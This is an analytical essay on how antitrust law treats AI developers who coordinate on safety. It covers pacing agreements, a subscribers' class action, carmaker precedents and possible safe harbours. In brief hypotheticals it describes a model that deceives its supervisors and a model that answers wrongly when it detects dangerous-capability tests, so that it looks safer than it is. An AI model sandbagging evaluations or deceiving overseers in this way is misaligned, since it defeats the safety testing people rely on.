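Slower progress can be considered a limit on output even if AI companies sell as many subscriptions as before. Suppose two developers each release a better model every six months and charge $20 a month, then agree to each release only one a year. Over two years, a subscriber to either service still pays $480 but gets two new models instead of four. If each release brings the same improvement as before, every skipped release leaves the subscriber's model further behind the one they would have had without the agreement.

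A lawyer could describe this loss as fewer products, worse products or less innovation. Holland & Knight expects a court could treat an agreement on any of these as a restriction of output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, similarly writes that rivals who pause together are formally agreeing to halt work on new products and keep them off the market, and that a court that saw the pause as an output restriction would hold it illegal per se.

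Developers might try to avoid that label by limiting what goes into a model. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could coordinate on the computing power they use for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. A cap on computing power resembles an agreement among farmers to plant fewer acres, which would foreseeably leave less wheat to sell even if no farmer had promised to sell less.

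A limit on using AI to improve AI is harder to classify. It rules out one method of research and leaves the others open, so a developer with better human researchers could still pull ahead. Courts have little experience with such a restriction, which gives developers an argument for the rule of reason. A plaintiff would point out, however, that the developers gave up this method because it is so fast.

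The firm also describes a milder arrangement, in which developers agree on checkpoints. For example, once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain rate of success, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before training it further or releasing it. A company with strong safety research might lose only a few weeks at a checkpoint, while a careless one might lose a year. Developers would still compete, partly over who can make a capable model safe first. Under a fixed limit on the rate of progress, a company would gain nothing by being good at safety, because it would have to wait as long as everyone else.

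Good motives would help little against the per se rule. Holland & Knight refers to *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), which concerned lawyers in Washington who defended people too poor to pay. The lawyers agreed to refuse new court appointments until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients. The Supreme Court still applied the per se rule to their agreement. An AI developer could reply that it wants to prevent a disaster and is not asking for more money. That distinction has some force, but the developers would still save on research and computing during the slowdown, so a court might doubt that safety was their only motive.

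Such a court could quote Amodei, who wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that careful companies should not lose their place to careless ones. An antitrust lawyer would read the same words as describing a cartel, which frees its members from the fear of losing customers to each other.

### Two cases about cleaner cars

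Carmakers have twice faced antitrust action for cooperating on technology that affects public health. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. Cars were a main cause of smog in Los Angeles, but equipment to reduce their emissions cost money without making them more attractive to buyers. The government alleged that the companies had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing this equipment. They shared their patents and, according to the complaint, also agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others.

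The companies settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing. They accepted a consent decree, a court order negotiated by the two sides, which barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls. Because the case never went to trial, it settled no point of law. But it shows that the Justice Department regarded a joint delay in improving a product as an antitrust violation, even without price fixing.

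In the European case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Although the companies had not fixed prices or divided customers, the Commission found a restriction by object, relying on Article 101's wording about limiting "technical development".

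Both groups of carmakers had agreed to hold back technology that would have protected the public. AI developers could fairly say their case is the opposite, because they would be holding back capability to protect the public. This difference matters most in Europe, where safety can count as progress under Article 101(3). It matters less to whether the agreement restricts competition at all. In both carmaker cases, the authorities objected that rivals had given up competing over how good their technology would be, and AI developers who agreed to slow down would likewise give up competing over the capability of their models.

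Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warned that developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of fixing quality, which means that competitors agree not to improve their products. His warning applies most directly to a common safety standard that also works as a ceiling. For example, four developers might agree to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge, and also agree not to advertise any further tests. The testing agreement raises safety for customers, but the advertising agreement, which is very close to what the German carmakers did, stops the developers from competing to raise it more.

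An agreement to slow the growth of capability can also be an agreement on quality, since most customers think a more capable model is a better one. The developers would answer that a model nobody can control is not better, however capable it is. They would have to prove this about the particular models they held back, which would be hard to do for a model that does not exist yet.

### Agreeing on safety and accepting the delay

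David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, has offered the most direct defence of pacing. Clubic reports that he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements which prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. If he is right, a court would apply the rule of reason, and the developers might win.

His claim about output depends on comparing a certain small loss with an uncertain large one. In an invented example, a slowdown costs AI customers $20 billion in delayed products, and a disaster costs them $500 billion, perhaps because governments shut down most AI services afterwards. The agreement then raises expected output if it cuts the probability of the disaster by more than 4 percentage points, because 4 per cent of $500 billion is $20 billion. Developers have no accepted way to estimate the real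 figures. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he gives no probability for this.

The engineers' case also poses a problem for Lawrence's claim. Their society could have argued that collapsing bridges reduce demand for engineering, so a ban on price competition increased output in the long run. The Supreme Court did not weigh any such gains, because it refused to consider whether competition was harmful in that market. Lawrence at least describes the benefit in terms that antitrust law recognises, but a judge might still treat the argument as a safety defence, particularly if most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who buy nothing from the developers.

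The ancillary restraints argument raises a different difficulty, because it requires a pacing agreement to be part of some larger deal. For example, a baker who sells her shop might promise not to open another on the same street for two years. The promise limits competition, but few people would buy the shop without it, so courts judge it as part of the sale. If AI companies promise each other only to go slower, there is no larger deal for that promise to support.

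John Bergmayer, legal director of the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies created this problem by the way they spoke. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only later at why the parties made it. In his view, the companies could have put the joint development of safety protocols first. Slower releases would then have been a consequence of that joint work, which would serve as the main activity that the ancillary-restraint argument requires.

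For example, several developers might design a test of whether a model will try to deceive its supervisors. The test takes six weeks, and they agree to run it on every new model. This can delay each release by up to six weeks, but the companies have not agreed on any release dates. A company that starts testing during training, or finds a way to run the test in three weeks, can release sooner. If they also agree that nobody will release a model before January, the date does not make the test work any better, and a court could strike down the date while leaving the test in place.

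The European Commission drew the same distinction when it examined the European carmakers' meetings. It accepted their work on a common filler neck for AdBlue tanks, quality standards for the fluid and shared software for dosing it. The companies broke the law when they went on to limit how well their cars would clean the exhaust.

Bergmayer's advice has a legal weakness and a practical one. Courts judge an agreement by what it does, whatever its title, and plaintiffs can demand the emails in which the companies chose its terms. If those emails showed that engineers needed six weeks for the test and executives asked for six months, the protocol would look like a disguised pause. The companies' public calls for a slowdown make that suspicion easier to raise. The practical weakness is that genuine safety protocols may delay models by weeks or months, while Amodei hoped for a year or two. The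 companies' defence would weaken the further they extended the delay beyond what the tests need.

### How binding can a pause be?

In June 2026, before the employees' letter, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. This prompted Felstead to ask how developers could arrange a pause with the least legal risk. He examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and informs the other developers, who stop work on similar models while researchers study the danger and find ways to reduce it. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

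The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone. Felstead sees little concern here, because a violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. In the strictest version, the developers sign a contract to pause together. That contract is a promise to reduce the supply of their products, so they risk treatment under the per se rule.

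In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when pauses begin. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though not safe. The developers make no direct promises to each other, but each knows that the rest have signed the same terms, and one company's failed test still stops work at another. A court could treat the auditor as the hub of a single agreement among them.

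To work, a pause needs clear commitments, notice of failures, verification and some penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that these same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but it would also be harder to tell whether a company had broken it.

Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but he does not think a company's lawyers can rely on that. They have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general whom a friendly federal government cannot control. He concludes that under current law Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against joining a coordinated pause, even if the companies solve the problem of verification.

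### The subscribers' lawsuit

Private plaintiffs acted first. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers live in Florida and California and pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, the four companies' chatbots, according to *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). They brought a proposed class action, a single case on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States.

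The plaintiffs allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's plan. Huamani reports that they trace the agreement's beginnings to the employees' letter in July. The harm they claim is that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They object to a "shortcut" by which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. In another line of the complaint, quoted by CBS News, they follow the reasoning of the engineers' case and argue that rivals may not decide among themselves that competing is "too dangerous".

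Subscribers who win such a case can claim triple damages and ask the court to forbid the agreement. The damages could be large even if each person lost little. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less, a million subscribers would lose $12 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $36 million. But the plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement had slowed progress, and by how much. Only six days had passed when they sued, and Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. An order against future coordination may be easier to justify than damages for past harm.

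SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, a private procedure that can keep customers out of court if their contracts require it. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had denied the company's request to separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether the four companies had agreed to anything.

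### When a public reply becomes an agreement

The lawsuit depends on the distinction between separate decisions and agreements, which The Indian Express explains with cars. Four carmakers may each decide to add a safety feature before building their next model, but they are not allowed to agree that none of them will make a faster car for the next few years. The two cases can look the same from outside because faster cars arrive late in both.

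Similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement in an American court, even when each company considers what the others are doing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint quoted a chief executive telling a newspaper that entering a rival's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement and do not fit independent choice equally well.

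Courts can find an agreement without evidence of a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, and every copy of the letter listed all eight recipients. He asked each distributor to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that his own cinemas had already shown. The distributors largely did what he asked. Although there was no evidence that they had discussed the plan with one another, the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had agreed, because each had joined the plan knowing that it needed the others.

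Public statements can serve the same purpose as that letter. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a conference call how the company would end a price war if its only competitor cooperated. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge under its own statute even if nobody accepts. It is harder to prove that a competitor accepted such an invitation. When Delta and AirTran both began to charge for a first checked bag in 2008, passengers pointed to hints executives had given in calls with investors. A federal court in Georgia let the case proceed, but in 2017 it ruled for the airlines, finding too little evidence that they had acted together.

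The subscribers can present Amodei's essay as an invitation and the three replies as acceptances. Openness is no defence in itself, since the engineers printed their canon and the Washington lawyers announced their boycott. The subscribers can also use the employees' letter. Courts give weight to evidence that a company did something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same, and the signers wrote that competitive pressure made slowing down alone very difficult. Alford similarly says that the companies want an exemption because they do not want to slow down alone while their rivals move at full speed.

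The defendants have good answers on the facts reported so far. The distributors in 1939 knew to insist on 25 cents, but Amodei's essay contains no rate of progress or release date that a rival could have accepted. Altman's one definite promise was to admit evaluators, which does not limit output. OpenAI also had its own reason to be careful. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face incident had forced it to pause training, well before the essay appeared. Amodei wrote that the useful forms of coordination would need government support, which suggests he thought the agreement still had to be made.

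The employees' letter has some protection because it was a request to the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from campaigning together for laws, even laws that would harm their rivals. A court can still admit such a campaign as evidence of what the companies intended in their other conduct. If the four companies later adopted similar limits on training within a few weeks of each other, the letter and the September posts would be much stronger evidence than they are now.

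European law also requires more than parallel behaviour, but the term "concerted practice" covers coordination short of an agreement. A company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market may have to show that it did not act on them. Public announcements are less risky than private messages because customers hear them too. But the Commission may still object when announcements are more useful to competitors than to customers, as the container shipping case showed.

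### Speed limits set by law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei still considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. The second step of his September plan was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, but he now describes it as governments and industry governing the pace together. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework, and he calls its measures voluntary and unilateral. If they are unilateral, Section 1 does not apply to them.

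A statute limiting the pace of development avoids the Section 1 problem because obeying a law is not an agreement with competitors. Suppose Congress forbade every developer to start a training run more than twice as large as its last one until a federal agency had examined the model from that last run. Developers would slow down and customers would wait just as long as under a private agreement, but the developers would not have promised each other anything. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution for this reason, though in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term.

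The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rents in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords argued that the city's rent control was price fixing. The limits would have been price fixing if the landlords had agreed on them among themselves, but the city had imposed them on its own authority. The Court held that such a restraint does not become concerted action just because people have to obey it.

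The government has to set the limit itself. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required wine merchants to follow prices that producers chose. The state enforced the prices but neither set nor reviewed them, so private companies were still restraining trade. A state that ordered developers to keep to a pace they had agreed on could face the same objection. Congress has more freedom because it can limit the Sherman Act by a later statute, but it would have to make its intention clear if it wanted companies to negotiate the pace.

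Even a limit set by Congress would protect only the slowdown it required. The European Commission fined the German carmakers for agreeing not to clean exhaust beyond the legal standard, even though the law did not require any of them to exceed it. If a statute allowed developers to double the size of their training runs each year, and they agreed to increase it by only 50 percent, Section 1 would apply to the extra restraint.

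## Does fear of antitrust law stop developers from cooperating on safety?

Developers who avoid a bare promise to slow down are probably reading the law correctly. But uncertainty about the law does harm if it makes them give up work that a court would have allowed, such as a call between two engineers about a flaw in their models. The evidence that this happens is thin and consists mostly of statements by companies, their advisers and people who want new legislation. Since 2025, the largest developers have started several joint projects without any new legal protection. Fear of antitrust law has probably made their cooperation slower and narrower, but it has not prevented it.

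### How caution can block a lawful call

Suppose an engineer finds a string of text that defeats her company's safeguards and wants to phone a rival's safety team. If they talk only about the flaw, the call is almost certainly lawful. But the company's lawyer cannot know in advance what else they will discuss, and may think it safest to refuse.

Some invented numbers show why that can be rational. The call is worth $400,000 to the company, mainly because the rival will return the favour. The lawyer puts the chance of a lawsuit at 1 per cent and its cost at $50 million, counting legal fees, executives' time and the risk of triple damages. The expected cost is $500,000, so the company is better off refusing. The call might also save the public $5 million, but the company earns none of that.

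With a guarantee against lawsuits, the company would gain $400,000 from the call, and the engineer could make it. But if the call also helped the rival improve its product, and that cost the company $600,000 in lost sales, the company would refuse even with the guarantee. Clearer law changes the outcome only where legal risk decides whether the company cooperates, and we need evidence of how often that happens.

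### What companies and their advisers report

In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination current antitrust law permits, Felstead reports. Anthropic has also written that clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Neither passage describes a project that Anthropic gave up.

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, went further and predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, developers' risk-averse lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this prediction, also reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, frequently cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central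 reason why the companies do not collaborate more.

The article also explains that a company's lawyers may never have to refuse anything, because legal review takes time and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. This is plausible, but nobody outside those conversations can check how many employees spoke or which projects they meant. The article was also written by people with a stake in the answer, who had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute. The institute later gave input on the bill that the article defends. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

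Some of their examples show reasonable caution about antitrust law. They imagine several companies that want to give the government more than 30 days with each unreleased model, but fear losing ground unless their rivals do the same. An agreement to wait longer would delay releases, and the authors say that public safety justifications for such restraints do not fare well in court, so a lawyer who advised against the agreement might be right.

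Business groups have made similar claims. According to MLex (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association told American antitrust agencies that without guidance firms "may underinvest in collaborative research". The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told the agencies that legal uncertainty burdens startups most, because an investigation can be very costly even when the conduct was lawful. It cited joint benchmarking of AI performance as an example of work that had become riskier. Both were arguing for rules that would suit the companies they represent or invest in.

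No published survey appears to have asked developers' lawyers or researchers how often antitrust concerns ended a project, and no company appears to have documented a specific safety project that it abandoned for this reason. Such records would be hard to obtain because American law generally keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential, and when researchers never ask for permission, there is no refusal to record. The lack of records is therefore only weak evidence that the fear is exaggerated.

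### The dispute over copied models

The closest thing to a documented case involves adversarial distillation, in which a company violates a rival's terms of service by training its own model on the answers of the rival's model. The new model can acquire many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. In early 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese companies had been doing this on a large scale.

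Developers have good reason to work together against copying, because a copier can spread its questions over thousands of accounts at several companies, so that each company sees only part of the pattern. Just Security lists information that would help expose the copying, including account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour. Developers could also compare hashed prompts, which are codes that reveal a match without showing the text.

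In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models. They were working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Ten days later a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, about the work, and his answer would have given a cautious company lawyer little reassurance. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he declined to comment on it specifically but said that his team monitored collaboration in AI and was open to "creative solutions".

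On 4 June Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified under oath before a House subcommittee. He said that antitrust law had led the Forum to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to talks about detecting distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter it at all. The transcript is in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

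The testimony and the April report are compatible if the companies were exchanging signs of copying but not planning a joint response. The testimony is the best available evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation, because Meserole named a particular conversation that had not taken place and gave the law as the reason. The evidence is still limited, since he did not describe a plan that lawyers had rejected, and the developers fund the organisation he runs.

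It is also unclear whether the caution was excessive. Suppose three developers agree to close every account on a shared list. A customer listed by mistake would lose access to most of the leading models and could sue the developers for organising a boycott. The developers would run much less legal risk if they shared technical warning signs and each decided alone which accounts to close. A lawyer had good reason to worry about a joint blacklist, but much less reason to stop the members from discussing countermeasures at all.

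The delay may have helped foreign developers catch up faster. Meserole testified that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading American ones, and that the gap had shrunk to four to six months. He thought distillation was connected with the change, though he could not say how much of the narrowing a joint response would have prevented.

### Cooperation that went ahead

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members can tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. All six have joined, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). The agreement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as cyberattacks. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to research and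 evaluations.

This shows that competing developers can set up a permanent channel for safety information under existing law. It is harder to tell how much they use it because the Forum has published very few details of how the sharing works, as Felstead notes. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Forum. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, but he also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share.

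In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging information and tested each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that they were looking for problems their own tests had missed, including made-up facts and unintended behaviour. Antitrust law did not stop these fierce competitors from running the tests or publishing the results.

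Felstead suspects that the developers left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust law. That may be so, but a developer with no legal worries might also have refused to show a rival its next product.

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as an industry in which competitors help one another on safety. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, citing The Information, reports that the three companies were also planning a body to set industry standards. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the body could not wait for the American government to take the lead.

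Lehane's statement is strong evidence that legal doubts did not prevent talks, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. He spoke for OpenAI, which wanted to look active on safety, and he did not say what the talks covered. According to Just Security, OpenAI was also among the developers that had suggested for years that antitrust concerns were a barrier. Lehane's account and the Institute for Law & AI's could both be true, because executives can bring their lawyers to a meeting about standards, whereas the institute was writing about ordinary employees who want to ask a colleague at another company a quick question.

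The order of events is also evidence against the simple theory that fear of antitrust law deters cooperation. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made the law less predictable. The Forum's agreement, the mutual tests, the work on copying and the September talks all came afterwards. But the dangers that prompted this cooperation were also growing, so it might have grown faster under clearer rules.

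### Lawsuits and reassurances

No antitrust agency appears to have challenged an AI safety collaboration. The new case in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) is the subscribers' private suit over the alleged slowdown. The lack of government cases suggests that federal agencies pose little danger, at least to the modest projects that developers have tried so far. But companies may have avoided a challenge by leaving out riskier work.

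Officials have drawn a similar distinction in public. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, The Indian Express reported. He was objecting to special treatment and did not threaten joint safety work. Stanley Woodward, by then head of the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate such work and invited developers to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Woodward and Kanter.

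Lawyers in private practice have also played down the problem. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, better legal advice could relieve much of the fear. However, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

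A friendly agency can't prevent a private lawsuit, and the subscribers sued three days after Lehane spoke. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they rely on public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption and Lehane's account of the talks as signs that the companies went ahead anyway. The subscribers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

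The suit may therefore create some of the fear that developers had reported earlier. A company lawyer can now point to a real case in which plaintiffs treated a question about the law as evidence of guilt. The plaintiffs are challenging an alleged slowdown, which is much riskier than exchanging test results. But a lawyer who advises hundreds of engineers may find it simpler to tell them not to contact rivals at all.

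### Other reasons to stay silent

Even without antitrust law, developers would have reasons to keep safety information to themselves, such as protecting trade secrets. A useful report about a flaw may have to explain how the company trained the model or how its safeguards work, and a rival can use that knowledge to build a better product.

Sharing a written warning also carries risks that an antitrust safe harbour would not remove. The warning can become evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Suppose a developer tells its rivals in March that its model helped a tester plan a cyberattack, and a criminal uses the model for a similar attack in May. The victims' lawyers would ask why the model had stayed on sale. The warning could also frighten customers if it reached the press. Meserole touched on this risk when he asked Congress to clarify when information that companies give voluntarily to the government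 may become public. He also wanted clearer rules under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of some technology abroad.

Rivalry between developers is easy to observe, though harder to measure. In March 2026, during a dispute involving Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) argued that a small number of corporate leaders and government officials held too much power over AI's future. Developers' interests also diverge on regulation. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have pushed for government reviews that would also cover models from lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of those competitors would prefer the government to concentrate on the two leaders.

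Sincere concern about safety can also discourage cooperation. According to an article in Lawfare, each developer may think itself more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep developing AI. A company that believes this will hesitate to share anything that helps a less careful rival catch up. But rivalry cannot fully explain why developers don't cooperate, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models despite being rivals.

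Looking at what developers tell the government would help to separate fear of antitrust law from other motives for secrecy, because antitrust law gives a company little reason to hide a flaw from a government testing institute. If a company tells the institute but not its competitors, antitrust fear and commercial advantage are both possible explanations. If it tells nobody, concerns about trade secrets, liability or reputation are more likely causes. The test is imperfect, because a company that trusts the government to keep a secret may not trust a rival.

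### Did companies share more once the law was clear?

Cybersecurity offers a partial test, because the United States removed most of the antitrust risk there. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because they had been "counseled that sharing of information among competitors may raise antitrust concerns". This is better evidence than any available for AI, since it came from the enforcers and not from companies seeking protection. The agencies responded by stating that such sharing was generally lawful, and Congress added statutory protection in December 2015.

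An article in Just Security cites this history as support for a similar law on AI. It says companies were still so uncertain after the statement that Congress had to act, and that the statute made the law much clearer, even though it may not have changed much of what was lawful. But the article gives no figures on whether companies shared more once the law was clearer. Fear of antitrust law had not stopped all sharing before 2014. Companies in several industries, including banking, had been pooling warnings through associations since around the end of the 1990s.

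Participation in the Department of Homeland Security's automated channel for exchanging threat data is a poor measure of cooperation between rivals. The department's inspector general has reviewed how many organisations take part, and such counts can show whether organisations found the channel worth joining. But they leave out banks that warn each other by phone or through an industry association. Participation could also fall because the data was of little use or because companies preferred private channels, or rise because attacks had become worse.

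Even a clear increase in sharing after 2015 would leave the role of antitrust law uncertain, because the statute also protected companies from some other lawsuits and from public disclosure of what they shared. A fairer test would compare sharing between competitors with sharing between companies that do not compete. If fear of antitrust law had been the main obstacle, sharing between two banks should have grown faster after 2015 than sharing between a bank and a power company. Both pairs gained the other protections, but only the banks had much reason to worry about antitrust law.

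## What legal protection exists, and what would a safe harbour add?

American law already protects some cooperation between rivals, but none of that protection reliably covers an urgent exchange of information about a dangerous model. The fastest protections concern cyberattacks, and those broad enough for AI safety require a contract or a government procedure that can take weeks or months. A new safe harbour would mostly add certainty to exchanges that are probably lawful today, but developers would need a statute to protect an agreement to delay a model.

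Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model gives wrong answers whenever it detects the standard tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which makes the model look safer than it is. Two rivals use the same tests, and their models may do the same. The developer wants all three companies to compare test records within two days and work out how to catch the deception. They would share their detection methods and the questions that let models recognise the tests, but no prices, customer names or launch dates.

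A court would probably judge this exchange under the rule of reason and uphold it. The companies' lawyers would still want protection from lawsuits, and protection from suits by a federal agency may not cover suits by a state or a customer.

### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

In April 2000 the FTC and the Department of Justice issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they judged joint work by rivals. The guidelines created "safety zones", in which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful without examining its circumstances. The general zone applied if the partners together held no more than 20 per cent of each market their work could affect. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that this zone excluded agreements that are illegal per se, agreements the agencies would challenge without a detailed study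 of the market, and collaborations that amount to mergers.

A separate zone covered research and development collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for the partners' own. If six companies did comparable research, a collaboration between three of them would qualify, but adding a fourth would take it out of the zone because only two companies would remain outside the project.

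Three leading AI developers would almost certainly hold more than 20 per cent of their market. Whether they met the research test would depend on which outside efforts the agencies counted. Felstead expects that neither zone would have helped frontier developers much, though he thinks the zones are a useful model for new guidance.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In a joint statement quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, they said they did so because case law had developed since 2000 and the guidelines relied on "outdated analytical methods". They also objected that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE replies that the agencies never presented the zones as changing the law, and used them only to tell companies which collaborations they were unlikely to spend resources on.

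Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner, now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. In its announcement, the Justice Department asked the public which topics and technologies the guidance should cover, and gave algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. AI safety was not among the examples, but several groups wrote in to ask that the guidance cover it.

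The inquiry appears to have produced no new guidelines by mid-November. The agencies were still revising the old ones in July, according to *The Prompt* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. On 17 November the Chamber published the views of its panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful, and one hoped for "prompt (!)" answers to companies that ask about a specific plan.

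### Asking the agencies in advance

The three developers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even after the first reply, the department may change its mind and sue. The FTC's advisory opinions work in a similar way, and the FTC can withdraw them.

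Both procedures often take months, as Just Security notes, so they are too slow for a warning that has to arrive by Wednesday. The agencies can work faster when they choose to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information, but even that would have been too slow for the three developers.

A letter could help if the developers asked for it before they had anything urgent to report. In 2014, after a review, the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a planned platform on which companies, including competitors, would anonymously share reports of cyberattacks. AI developers could likewise ask the department to review a permanent channel for safety warnings, specifying what the companies may send and who may read it. Once they had a favourable letter, an engineer could use the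 channel on the day she found a problem.

Felstead suggests that developers may not have tried this because they fear the answer. If the department declines to state its intentions, they will have drawn its attention to their plans without gaining any certainty. He thinks the department could reduce this fear by inviting such requests.

### The statement on cyberthreats

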